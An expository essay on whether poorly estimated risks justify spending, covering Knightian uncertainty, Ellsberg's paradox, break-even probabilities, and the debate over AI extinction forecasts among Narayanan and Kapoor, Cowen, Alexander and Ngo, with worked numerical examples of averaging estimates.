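# Whether poorly estimated risks justify spending to reduce them

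## What makes a risk estimate poor, and what decision depends on it

A risk is poorly estimated when nobody knows the probability of the loss, or when competent estimates of it differ by orders of magnitude. Rare catastrophes are the usual examples, because there are few past cases from which to calculate a frequency. Governments, firms and charities must still decide whether to spend money on reducing such risks. How they should decide is a question in decision theory, the study of choice between options with uncertain results. The standard method is to multiply the probability of a loss by its size and compare the product with the cost of prevention. When estimates of the probability differ by a factor of a thousand, two people who agree about everything else can use this method and reach opposite conclusions about whether to spend.

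Some writers would give poor risk estimates no weight in a budget. Others would act on the best guess, perhaps discounted for its weakness, protect against the worst plausible case, or spend first on finding out more. They disagree partly about what kind of ignorance is involved, and economists have had terms for the different kinds since the 1920s.

### Risk, ambiguity and ignorance

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight divided what people ordinarily call risk into risk and uncertainty. In cases of risk, people know how outcomes are distributed over a group of similar instances, either by calculation, as with dice, or from statistics, as with house fires. He called everything else uncertainty, and said it usually arises because the situation is so nearly unique that nobody can assemble such a group.

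Knight distinguished measurable risk from unmeasurable uncertainty to explain profit. A firm that knows the odds of every outcome can spread its losses over many ventures and treat them as a fixed cost, which competition then builds into prices. Knight argued that profit comes from outcomes whose odds nobody can measure.

Knight's work only partly supports refusing to put numbers on unique events. In a less often repeated part of his argument, he saw "no difference for conduct" between a measurable risk and an unmeasurable uncertainty when a decision is taken on its own. The person turns an opinion into a rough fraction of successes in a number of trials, and feels about it as they would about any other odds. Knight qualified this by adding that few decisions really stand alone, because the errors in one person's many judgements partly cancel. The clearest exception is a decision that stakes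 a whole fortune or a life. He also noted that a person can estimate a probability and separately judge how far to trust the estimate.

Richard Zeckhauser (2010), in *Investing in the Unknown and Unknowable*, added a third level, at which even the list of possible outcomes is missing.

| Zeckhauser's term | Possible outcomes | Their probabilities | What an investor needs, in his view |
|---|---|---|---|
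| Risk | Known | Known | Portfolio optimisation |
| Uncertainty | Known | Unknown | Portfolio optimisation and decision theory |
| Ignorance | Unknown | Unknown | All of the above, inference from what other parties do and, ideally, skills that complement the money |

The middle row is Knight's uncertainty. Decision theorists now mostly call it ambiguity, which is clearer because "uncertainty" in ordinary speech covers all three rows. Zeckhauser's example for the bottom row is AIDS when it had killed 31 people in the United States. He writes that no one then would have predicted an epidemic that killed tens of millions and disrupted the economies of poor countries. He thinks people cannot sensibly assign probabilities to outcomes they cannot name, but that investors can still do well in such situations.

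Many disputed risks fall between the lower two rows. People can describe the loss well enough (a city destroyed, a harvest gone) but cannot list all the ways it might happen.

### Chance in the world and lack of knowledge

Engineers distinguish aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance in the world, as with a dice roll, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the analyst does not know. Mark Boslough (2019), in *Uncertainty and Risk at the Catastrophe Threshold*, explains the difference with a revolver. With one round in six chambers, the chance of a shot on the first pull is one in six. If the round is removed, the calculated chance is zero. But the person in front of the barrel may not have watched closely or checked every chamber, and the experimenter may be using a trick. This remaining doubt is epistemic, and looking inside the cylinder would reduce it.

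The division between random and epistemic uncertainty depends on the question. *Uncertainty and Uncertainties*, a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission lecture on assessing the risk of nuclear plants, gives the example of a crack spreading through a weld, which depends on the copper content and the shape of the flaw at that spot. Those conditions are statistical scatter if the location is picked at random, but for one particular location they are facts that an inspector could in principle find out. Similarly, a National Academies panel on earthquake hazard found that at a site in the eastern United States, the epistemic part of the uncertainty would be much larger if analysts stopped treating earthquakes as a homogeneous random process.

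A coin shows what the two kinds do to a probability. Let f be the coin's chance of landing heads. If f is in doubt, and π(f) describes how plausible each value is, then the probability of heads on the next toss is the average of f over that doubt:

P(heads) = ∫ f π(f) df

The probability of heads on a single toss is one half for a coin known to be fair, and also for a coin of unknown bias if every chance of heads from 0 to 1 seems equally plausible. This is Knight's remark about single decisions in mathematical form. The probability of ten heads in a row, however, is 1 in 1,024 for the fair coin and 1 in 11 for the unknown one, because the unknown coin may be heavily biased towards heads. The estimates also differ after a single head, when the probability of heads on the next toss is still one half for the fair coin but rises to two thirds for the unknown one.

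An estimate can be poor because it rests on few cases. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission lists 3 failures in 713 trials for explosive valves and 214 in 75,452 for emergency diesel generators. The failure rates are similar, about 0.4% and 0.3%, but one more failure would raise the valve rate by a third and the generator rate by less than one two-hundredth.

The model may also be wrong, in which case more data of the same sort will not help much. Analysts who compared a formula for how fast fire spreads along cables with experiments estimated that the real speed was about 15 times the formula's figure, with a plausible range of 4 to 57 times. The analysis may leave things out too. The Commission lists sabotage, design errors and newly recognised hazards among the known gaps in its own kind of study, and accepts that there may be others no one has recognised. These unrecognised gaps are where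 the engineers' scheme overlaps with Zeckhauser's bottom row.

### Ellsberg's urns

Ambiguity would pose little problem for decision theory if people dealt with it by assigning their own probabilities to events. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage showed that anyone whose preferences obey a short list of axioms behaves as if they had a subjective probability for every event, a measure of how strongly they expect it, and chose the option with the best average result. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Daniel Ellsberg looked for reasonable people whose choices fit no such probabilities.

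He imagined two urns. One holds 50 red balls and 50 black, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in an undisclosed proportion. A bet pays $100 if the ball drawn is the colour bet on and nothing otherwise. Most people prefer to draw from the 50–50 urn whether the bet is on red or on black.

Let q be the probability that such a person gives to drawing red from the undisclosed urn. Preferring the 50–50 urn when betting on red implies that q is less than one half, but preferring it when betting on black implies that q is more than one half, since the probability of black is 1 − q. No value of q satisfies both. It would have been consistent to be indifferent between the urns, with q at one half, or to prefer the undisclosed urn for one colour and the 50–50 urn for the other.

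Ellsberg's better-known version uses one urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Most people would rather bet on red than on black. But when the choice is between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow", most choose "black or yellow", which they know covers 60 balls. A yellow ball pays the same under either of these bets, so it gives no reason to switch from red to black. Savage's axioms require anyone who prefers red in the first choice to prefer "red or yellow" in the second.

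Ellsberg put these problems to some of the leading theorists of the day. Paul Samuelson's answers obeyed the axioms. Savage's own did not, and on reflection he stood by his answers. A minority consistently preferred the unknown odds, and Ellsberg thought them no less reasonable than the majority. He wrote that the cautious majority do not expect the worst, but act as if it were somewhat more likely than their best estimate. This is a milder form of the maxmin rule, which picks the option with the best expected result under the least favourable plausible probability. In *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, a survey of later work, Machina and Siniscalchi (2013) regard the phenomenon as ubiquitous outside the laboratory.

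The evidence is weaker for losses. In *The Valuation of Insurance under Uncertainty*, Di Mauro and Maffioletti (2001) compare what a traveller would pay for flight insurance with an established airline, whose low accident record is public, and with a new airline about which little is known. Standard theory gives the same price for both if the average probability of a crash is the same. Ambiguity aversion, the preference for known odds over unknown odds with the same average, would usually raise the price for the new airline. In their laboratory auctions, vague probabilities had only a weak effect on what people would pay, and earlier experiments on losses had found effects in both directions.

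None of this settles whether the preference is a mistake. If it is, two dangers with the same best estimate should get the same budget, even if one estimate is less reliable. If Ellsberg was right that people with this preference are reasonable, the difference in reliability can by itself justify different budgets.

### The break-even probability

Spending to reduce a risk is usually judged against the expected loss, which is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. Boslough reports a calculation of this kind by the astronomer Martin Rees, who said in 2015 that asteroid risk justified spending $1 billion a year. Rees assumed that an impact every few million years would kill a billion people, valued each life at several million dollars, and added a decade of world output at $100 trillion a year. At $3 million a life and one impact every four million years, for instance, the loss is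 $4,000 trillion, or $1 billion a year. Prevention could be worth at most that amount, and only if it removed the whole risk.

Real measures remove part of a risk, so the calculation needs one more term. Let C be the cost of the measure, L the size of the loss, p the probability of the loss over the period that the measure covers, and s the share of that probability that the measure removes. Without the measure the expected loss is pL. With it, the expected total is C + (1 − s)pL. The measure pays for itself when the reduction, spL, exceeds C, which happens when

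p > C / (sL)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability.

Suppose a measure costs $10 million and halves the chance of a $100 billion loss, and competent estimates of that chance run from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100. The break-even probability is $10 million divided by half of $100 billion, or 1 in 5,000.

| Estimated chance | Expected loss without the measure | Expected saving | Saving minus cost |
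|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $1 million | $0.5 million | −$9.5 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | $10 million | $5 million | −$5 million |
| 1 in 5,000 | $20 million | $10 million | 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $100 million | $50 million | +$40 million |
| 1 in 100 | $1 billion | $500 million | +$490 million |

The lowest estimate is a twentieth of the break-even figure and the highest is fifty times it. Paying wastes an expected $9.5 million if the lowest estimate is right, while refusing to pay forgoes an expected $490 million if the highest is right. This difference favours paying only if the high estimates belong in the range, which a sceptic will deny.

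Estimates of the measure's effectiveness and the size of the loss can also be weak. If the measure removes 1% of the risk instead of half, the break-even probability rises to 1 in 100, and even the highest estimate of the risk no longer justifies buying it. Boslough notes that some people would put an infinite value on the human species. The break-even probability then falls to zero, so any chance of losing the species justifies any expense. He distrusts this result because it could mean wrecking an economy to prevent something that almost certainly will not happen. The formula also counts every dollar equally, but a loss that would ruin the payer matters more than its dollar amount, as in Knight's exception for the whole fortune. Accounting for this lowers the break-even probability.

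### Paying, declining or learning, and whether the number is reliable

A decision-maker with this table can pay the $10 million, do nothing, or pay a smaller sum to learn more before choosing. Knight listed both control of the future and better prediction among the ways to deal with uncertainty. Learning can reduce only epistemic uncertainty, and the loss may happen before the learning is finished. It is worth nothing unless some possible finding would change the choice. This buyer should pay whether the probability is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100, so a study that could only distinguish between those two would be useless. A study that could distinguish 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 1,000 might be worth millions, because its result could change the decision. Decision theorists call the expected improvement from learning before choosing the value of information.

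Arguments about poorly estimated risks often conflate whether the estimate is reliable with whether the spending is justified. Di Mauro and Maffioletti describe how Keynes, in 1921, distinguished the probability a person assigns to a proposition from the weight of the evidence behind that judgement. An estimate's reliability depends on that weight. Whether to spend also depends on what the measure costs, how well it works and how large the loss could be.

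The right decision can change with the measure's price even when the estimates are equally poor. If the same measure cost $400,000, it would break even at 1 in 125,000, which is below every estimate in the range, so everyone should buy it. At $2 billion, it would break even at 1 in 25, which is above every estimate, so nobody should. A good estimate doesn't guarantee a purchase either. If everyone agreed, on excellent evidence, that the chance was 1 in 100,000, the $10 million measure would still reduce expected losses by only $500,000. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly advises its analysts to ask whether a plausible change in an assumption could lead to a different decision.

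At $10 million, the level of risk that would justify the spending falls in the middle of the range of estimates, so the decision depends on how good those estimates are. People who trust the high estimates should pay, but those who trust the low ones should not. People who trust neither need another way to decide, or a reason not to spend the money.

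## The case against spending on numbers nobody can justify

People who trust neither the high estimates of a risk nor the low ones may decide to keep both out of the budget. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for this in one disputed case, the probability that AI will cause human extinction. Some people had given governments such estimates as a reason to restrict AI. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that unique events can have probabilities, but they object that these estimates are too unreliable to support public policy. They allow that this could change.

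### Three ways to justify a probability

In their view a forecaster has only three known ways to convince a sceptic: induction, deduction and subjective judgement.

An inductive estimate takes a frequency from past cases, which form its reference class. A car insurer might use the accidents of all drivers in a city, then narrow the class by age or type of car. Different choices might move the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. For human extinction from AI, people have tried the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nobody can learn from these whether a superintelligent AI will be built or whether people will lose control of it. They concede that the difference from car insurance is one of degree, because no reference class is ever uniquely correct. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock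 has defended the method even for events that looked unprecedented. For example, analysts could class a Greek exit from the eurozone with failed negotiations or with forced currency conversions. Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction by AI resembles past events far less than a Greek exit would.

A deductive estimate comes from a reliable model of how the event would happen. In one of Conan Doyle's stories, Sherlock Holmes puts his chance of catching a thief at two thirds because he knows the man is searching a known set of plaster busts for a jewel. Asteroid impacts allow similar estimates because they are purely physical. AI extinction would depend on technical progress and on how governments respond, and nobody has a reliable model of either. Some forecasters have calculated how much computing power a human-level AI would need by assuming that it must match the human brain. Narayanan and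 Kapoor consider that assumption much shakier than the ones behind asteroid estimates, and it has no bearing on whether people would lose control of such an AI.

That leaves subjective probability, the forecaster's own judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this judgement still needs an inductive or deductive basis, even though the forecaster doesn't have to show it. As evidence, they cite a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, in which participants spent months trying to persuade one another. The median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among forecasters with strong records. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, while a quarter of the forecasters gave figures too small to tell from zero on the published graph. The participants' written reasons contained plenty of speculation about how AI might behave but few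 quantitative models. Narayanan and Kapoor think a good record on other questions doesn't make these estimates reliable, because nobody can measure skill at forecasting such rare events.

Critics also suspect the estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. A few elections would reveal a group of election forecasters' bias towards incumbents, but no comparable series of results will correct forecasts of extinction.

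This is a strong case against relying on any one figure, but a weaker one against using numbers at all, and Narayanan and Kapoor do not avoid them entirely. When Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%, they remarked that this was about a thousand times too high for the label, which implies a threshold near 0.015%, or 1 in 6,700. They also consider some estimates better than others, saying that if anyone must use the tournament's figures, the forecasters' deserve more trust than the AI experts'.

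### Legitimacy and the burden of proof

A poor estimate can still be useful, so Narayanan and Kapoor need a further premise to argue that governments should not base policy on one. They take from liberal political theory the principle that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that acts on a forecast, unlike someone who predicts the winner of a horse race, must therefore be able to explain it to the public, and can do so only if the forecaster has explained it first. This duty is stronger when a policy imposes large burdens that fall unevenly. They give the example of restricting the release of open AI models, which would mean asking the people and companies that benefit from such models to give them up because of a speculative danger.

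The premise applies only to governments. Narayanan and Kapoor say that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers, so their premise doesn't rule out a charity spending its donors' money on a poorly estimated risk. The premise also counts more against restrictions than against spending. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they contrast licences for developing AI models with more funding for defences against AI risks, and object only to the licences on this ground. Taxpayers have to pay for the defences, but governments routinely spend tax money on things that some reasonable taxpayers think pointless.

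One objection is that, if AI is dangerous, leaving it unrestricted also imposes a risk on people who did not agree to it. A reasonable person can reject both the belief that AI will kill everyone and the belief that it is safe enough to build without controls. The premise favours the developers only if limiting someone's freedom needs more justification than letting them put others at risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor discuss why forecasters might overestimate the risk, but deliberately leave out why they might underestimate it. The two argue that because advocates are using high estimates to justify limits on freedom, the advocates have to defend those estimates. The two would demand the same scrutiny of low estimates if anyone used those to justify restrictions.

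A burden of proof determines what to do when neither side has proved its case, but it isn't evidence about how likely the disaster is. Criminal courts place the burden on the prosecution because they regard convicting an innocent person as the worse mistake, and we can also ask which mistake would be worse when deciding whether to spend. In the earlier example of the $10 million measure, refusing wrongly could cost about fifty times as much as paying needlessly. If the highest and lowest estimates are both credible, the burden therefore falls on the person who refuses. The balance changes when the measure is a ban on a valuable technology, because the ban could cost far more than $10 million and its cost is also hard to estimate.

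### What Narayanan and Kapoor would still support

Narayanan and Kapoor say governments should do something about extinction risk from AI. They reject restrictions on AI development and favour policies that would be worth having even if the risk were negligible. A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, reads their 2025 essay as opposing only overly aggressive safety laws, such as the AI bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024.

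Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay repeats the three-way argument and adds a category, the speculative risk. They call a risk speculative if people do not know whether the true risk is zero and research could in principle settle the matter. One example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either going to hit or not, and further measurements resolved the question. They also include the danger that an advanced AI pursues goals its makers did not intend and causes a catastrophe. They exclude nuclear war because more observation would do little to settle whether one will happen.

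The distinction is a good reason to pay for more research, which they do recommend, but not to give the risk less weight in the meantime. In a single decision that can't wait, the expected loss is the same whichever kind of uncertainty lies behind the 2%. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster progress in AI, lists the idea that speculative risks deserve low priority among the claims it disputes in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*.

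They have since kept the same position but softened it somewhat. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they warn policymakers against "the false comfort of prediction", and they still list the 2024 essay among their foundational work in *At a glance*, a guide to their newsletter. In a 2026 interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan said that existential threats were valid to worry about and that he was glad people were researching them. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he added that their framework holds unless the trend breaks, for instance if AI systems begin to improve themselves recursively, a possibility he thinks people should take seriously.

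### Cowen's agnosticism and Alexander's reply

The economist Tyler Cowen (2023), in *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, is even more doubtful about what anyone can know. He argues that nobody at the start of printing or fossil fuels foresaw what they would lead to, and that nobody can foresee the long-run effects of AI. He recommends "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario, including extinction, is unlikely. He also thinks that arguing at length makes people gloomier than they should be, because it is easier to describe how a society might be destroyed than how all its parts would go on working together.

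Cowen imagines a critic asking whether he would board a plane if he had no idea whether it could land. He answers that nobody can stay on the ground. Americans have lived through an unusual period of safety and slow technological change, and he expects it to end whatever they decide about AI. He argues that going ahead would at least bring large benefits along with the upheaval, while waiting might let China take the lead. He still supports work on alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, and has funded some of it through Emergent Ventures, his grant programme.

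The blogger Scott Alexander replied to Cowen in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023). The safe uncertainty fallacy is to reason that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. Alexander thought of three ways to make Cowen's argument work and rejected them all, partly through a thought experiment in which astronomers spot a 100-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth.

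Cowen might mean that human extinction events are so rare that we should start from a low base rate and move away from it only on strong evidence. But nobody has a base rate for alien starships, and Alexander shows how easily people can get different ones for AI by choosing different comparisons. None of the hundred or so major inventions since the start of farming has wiped out humanity, which suggests a rate of 0%. By his count, about a dozen human ancestors gave rise to a more intelligent species that then wiped them out, which suggests 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about reference classes therefore counts against the sceptic's low estimate as much as the pessimist's high one.

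Cowen might instead mean that extinction is only one of many possible futures, so if there are 100, its probability is 1%. But the aliens might be missionaries, scientists, or travellers who need uranium, and by this reasoning every new story would make the starship seem safer. Alexander objects that nobody has made sure the stories are equally specific or equally likely. More than one future could also end in extinction. If 30 of 100 equally likely futures do, each has a probability of only 1%, but the chance of extinction is 30%. The total risk can therefore be large even if Cowen is right that every specific scenario is unlikely.

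Alexander's remaining guess is that a claim nobody can prove gets a probability of zero. He compares this with how doctors, as he tells it, responded to the new coronavirus in early 2020. They found no studies on whether it spread between people, announced that there was no evidence that it did, and opposed precautions, even though the lack of studies left the question open.

These replies work against Cowen's suggestion that extinction need not impress anyone because it is as remote as every other future. They don't address his point about the plane, which none of the three readings includes and which has a different weakness. Even if the old stability is ending anyway, extinction could be more likely if AI development continues at full speed than if it slows down. Cowen has to compare these two risks, which he says nobody can do. Instead of an estimate, he offers the record of earlier technologies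 such as fire and printing, which he thinks did more good than harm. That record is also a reference class, and it could never include an invention that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to record it.

### Does total ignorance mean 50%?

Alexander ends by proposing his own rule that anyone who is totally uncertain about a statement, such as "bloxors are greeblic", should give it a probability of 50%, and that anyone who gives another number must have a specific reason.

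The trouble is that the answer depends on how the statement is worded. Take a second statement, "bloxors are greeblic and florpish". It is just as meaningless to the reader, so the rule assigns it 50% too. But write G for greeblic and F for florpish, and the probability of F given G is

P(F | G) = P(G and F) / P(G) = 0.5 / 0.5 = 1

Suppose someone who knows nothing about bloxors assigns a 50% probability to "this bloxor is greeblic" and also to "this bloxor is greeblic and florpish". Together, those numbers imply that the bloxor is certain to be florpish if it is greeblic. To avoid this, at least one of the statements must get a different number, and total ignorance gives no guidance on which. Real risks have the same problem. Splitting the possibilities evenly gives extinction a 50% chance if the options are that humanity survives or does not, but a one-in-three chance if they are that humanity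 flourishes, declines or dies out.

Alexander's objection to counting scenarios therefore also applies to his own rule, which counts two scenarios and treats them as equally likely. In the earlier example of a coin with an unknown bias, one half was reasonable because nothing distinguished heads from tails, but survival and extinction are not symmetrical in this way. Allowing people to give no precise number might save the rule. A commenter in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, *I can’t conveniently assume good and bad unknown unknowns ‘cancel out’*, similarly questioned whether having no clue should mean 50%. The person answering agreed that beliefs need not be precise, but had never found a satisfactory account of imprecise beliefs.

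Part of Alexander's point holds without the 50% figure. Calling a danger "distant" is an estimate, and uncertainty alone can't justify that estimate. But he attributed his own 33% figure for AI to long thought about the question, so Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly ask him to show his reasoning too.

### Uncertainty cuts both ways

A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay made a related complaint. The reader asked how Narayanan and Kapoor can say that restricting AI is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk if nobody can estimate that risk. The reader also asked whether, if policies should be worth having when the risk is negligible, they should also be worth having when it is high.

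Doubt about a model can raise an estimate as well as lower it. Suppose an analyst's model puts the chance of a loss at 1 in 100,000, and she is 90% sure that the model is sound. If she would say 1 in 100 without it, her overall estimate is

0.9 × 0.00001 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001

or about 1 in 1,000, a hundred times what the model gave. A pessimist whose model gives 90%, with the same doubts and the same fallback, comes down to about 81%. Modesty pulls both towards the fallback figure, so it reassures only people whose fallback is already low. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom's advice to include this sort of error in any overall estimate, and reply that the result must then be a guess, because no model can calculate the chance that it is itself wrong. They are right about that, but a sceptic who is sure the risk is negligible has made a guess of the same kind.

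In *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* (2023), Richard Ngo thinks many of these arguments start because people report probabilities under different conventions. Under what he calls inside view norms, people report what their model of the world implies, without adjusting for flaws they cannot identify. Under Knightian norms, they adjust for such flaws before reporting. Someone who can't imagine humans and aliens cooperating might still put the chance at 10% or 30%, because imagination often fails on such subjects. A person asked 200 years ago which science would be moving fastest in 2023 could not have answered computer science, however carefully they considered the sciences they knew.

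Ngo describes a conversation in which one person puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 90%, meaning they see very few ways for AI to go well. The other person assumes the 90% includes an allowance for unknown flaws, and replies that nobody can predict the future that well. The two never discuss the reasons for the estimate. Ngo says this kept happening in his debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists about AI. He advises people to describe what their model shows and add that the number would change with a different allowance for the unknown.

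Ngo also connects this to the burden of proof. Someone might honestly assign 10% to disaster, 30% to safety and 60% to "my way of thinking about this may be wrong". Ngo says people often add the 60% to whichever side they think does not have to prove its case, so disaster gets 10% if the burden is on the pessimist and 70% if it is on the optimist. He admits to doing this himself and calls it unprincipled.

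Better reporting would not end every dispute. One commenter on Ngo's post thought that Cowen and Yudkowsky really disagree about how to reason, since Cowen wants to treat AI as societies have treated earlier technologies and Yudkowsky thinks that is the wrong approach.

### What each argument would rule out

Sceptics often combine four arguments that have different consequences for spending. The earlier example shows how much those consequences differ. In it, a $10 million measure halves the chance of a $100 billion loss, so it breaks even if the initial chance is 1 in 5,000.

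One argument against spending counts an unproven risk as zero, which rules out every measure that costs anything. This argument is the hardest to defend, because zero is more precise than any of the estimates the sceptic rejects. Neither Cowen nor Narayanan and Kapoor make it.

A low base rate rules out a measure only if it costs too much for a risk that small. A base rate of 1 in 100,000 rules out the measure at $10 million but not at $400,000. Anyone who argues from a base rate also needs a reference class, and so cannot also claim that none exists.

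A measure's effects may be as uncertain as the risk it is meant to reduce. In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say that it is uncertain even whether AI policies will help or harm, and that limiting powerful AI to a few organisations could make catastrophe more likely. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the $10 million measure halves the risk and a 40% chance that it raises it by half. On average, the measure then reduces the risk by 10%, so the break-even probability rises from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 1,000. At even odds, the average effect is zero and the measure is not worth buying at any price. This uncertainty can be enough reason to reject a particular restriction, but it is a weaker reason to reject research, or defences that are unlikely to do harm.

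A commenter on the 2024 essay pointed out that even the starting risk is unclear for AI. Astronomers can calculate the chance that an asteroid will hit Earth if nobody tries to deflect it. But companies make their AI systems more controllable as an ordinary part of building a product, so it is hard to say what the risk would be without any mitigation.

Finally, better-measured problems may deserve the money first. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that governments have to prioritise, and spend little on the threat of alien invasion. Suppose $10 million spent on a well-understood problem would reliably prevent $30 million of losses. If only $10 million is available, the disputed measure must have an expected saving of more than $30 million to be the better choice, which means the risk must exceed about 1 in 1,700. If there is money for both projects, the disputed one has to meet only its original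 threshold of 1 in 5,000. This ranking is based on expected savings, so someone who chose the well-understood project even when the other had a higher expected saving would be showing ambiguity aversion, and would need to defend that preference separately.

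## The case for acting on the best available estimate

Someone who refuses to estimate a risk still has to decide whether to pay for protection against it. Bayesians, who treat a probability as a measure of how strongly a person expects something, argue that either decision is a bet on whether the loss will happen. In their view, people who decide without stating a probability still act on an implicit one, which is harder for others to check. It is better to form the best estimate the evidence allows, state it and act on it.

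### Choices imply odds

In his 1926 essay *Truth and Probability*, the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey proposed measuring the strength of a belief by the odds at which a person would act on it. In his example, anyone who goes to the station is betting that the train will run, and would stay home if they doubted it enough.

Ramsey also argued that people whose beliefs break the laws of probability can be led to accept bets that lose money whatever happens. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that it will rain tomorrow and a 60% chance that it will stay dry. They should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it stays dry. Together the tickets cost $1.20 and always pay $1, so the buyer loses 20 cents in either case. Savage's axioms lead to a similar conclusion, starting from preferences between options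 instead of bets.

In the running example, a $10 million measure halves the chance of a $100 billion loss, so it breaks even if that chance is 1 in 5,000. A buyer who accepts those figures and refuses the measure is acting as if the chance is below 1 in 5,000. If the same buyer would pay $400,000 for it, they are acting as if the chance is between 1 in 125,000 and 1 in 5,000. Asking about more prices would narrow the range, even if the buyer never mentioned a probability.

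Inconsistent choices can waste money here too, even when the estimate is poor. Suppose a government refuses this measure but spends $10 million on another that removes only 5% of the same risk. The second measure breaks even at 1 in 500, so buying it makes sense only if the chance is above that, while refusing the first makes sense only if the chance is below 1 in 5,000. Funding the first measure instead would remove ten times as much risk for the same money, whatever the true probability is.

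The philosopher Huw Price applies this reasoning to disputed dangers in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023). He compares warnings about AI with those that engineers gave before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Price points out that the engineers, like the AI critics, had no large statistical trials to give them objective probabilities. Risk managers often have to extract numbers from experts' qualitative and contested judgements. He sees no alternative to this when doing nothing is itself one of the options.

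This is a good answer to anyone who thinks doing nothing avoids the problem. It doesn't show that the implied odds are accurate, and it doesn't meet Narayanan and Kapoor's demand that a government be able to justify its odds to the public. It also doesn't show that all of a person's choices must fit one probability. A Bayesian has to say that Ellsberg's subjects, whose choices fit no single probability, should change their minds, but Savage himself declined to change his.

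### Why only the mean matters

Suppose a decision-maker gives equal weight to the lowest and highest estimates in the example, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100. With a loss of size L, the expected loss is

0.5 × 0.00001 × L + 0.5 × 0.01 × L = 0.005005 × L

A risk that everyone agreed was about 1 in 200 would give the same answer. In general, if the decision-maker gives weight wᵢ to each possible probability pᵢ, then

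expected loss = Σ wᵢ pᵢ L = L × Σ wᵢ pᵢ

The loss is the same whichever probability is correct, so the expected loss depends only on the weighted mean of the probabilities. At a mean of 1 in 200, the chance is 25 times the break-even figure, and the $10 million measure saves an expected $250 million.

Nearly all of the mean comes from the high estimate. If the low estimate fell from 1 in 100,000 to zero, the mean would still be 1 in 200. The measure is worth buying as long as the high estimate has a weight above about 2%, so a buyer would need to be almost certain that the high estimate is wrong to justify refusing.

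The probability in this calculation has to be the chance of a disaster over the whole period that the measure covers. Suppose one expert puts the yearly chance of a disaster at 5% and another puts it at 0.1%, and a decision-maker trusts them equally. Over 50 years, the first figure implies a 92% chance of at least one disaster and the second implies 5%, for an average of 49%. Averaging the yearly rates first would give 2.55% a year, or 73% over 50 years, which is too high because the decision-maker thinks the yearly rate is either 5% or 0.1%.

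For a single choice that can't wait, someone who minimises expected loss has no reason to treat a poorly estimated 1 in 200 risk differently from a well estimated one. The same is true if the loss would ruin them and they measure it in some unit other than dollars. If they can learn more before choosing, the range of plausible probabilities does matter, because a wide range leaves more to discover.

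### Which average to use

The geometric mean of two estimates is the square root of their product. For the example it is

√(0.00001 × 0.01) ≈ 0.00032

or about 1 in 3,200. This is only 1.6 times the break-even figure, compared with 25 times for the ordinary, or arithmetic, mean. Forecasters usually take the geometric mean of the odds, p/(1 − p), which is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds. For probabilities this small, the result is almost identical.

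The median can also be far below the mean. A decision-maker might spread their belief evenly over the orders of magnitude between the two estimates, so that the chance is as likely to be between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 as between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. The median would then be about 1 in 3,200, but the mean would be about 1 in 690.

| Summary of the estimates | Probability | Multiple of break-even | Expected saving minus cost |
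|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of the two extremes | 1 in 200 | 25 | +$240 million |
| Mean of a belief spread evenly over the orders of magnitude | 1 in 690 | 7 | +$62 million |
| Median of that belief, or geometric mean of the extremes | 1 in 3,200 | 1.6 | +$6 million |

All three figures support buying at $10 million. At $20 million, the break-even figure would be 1 in 2,500, and only the two means would support buying.

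An online essay, *Average probabilities, not log odds*, defends the arithmetic mean. It describes three experts and three events, exactly one of which must happen. Each expert gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two. The geometric mean of the odds gives each event 32.5%, for a total of only 97.5%. The arithmetic mean gives each event one third. A commenter suggests rescaling the geometric figures to total 100%, but then the probability of one event would depend on whether anybody had asked about the others. The essay also says the arithmetic mean is exactly right when one expert has a sound model, the others add nothing useful, and nobody knows which expert is which.

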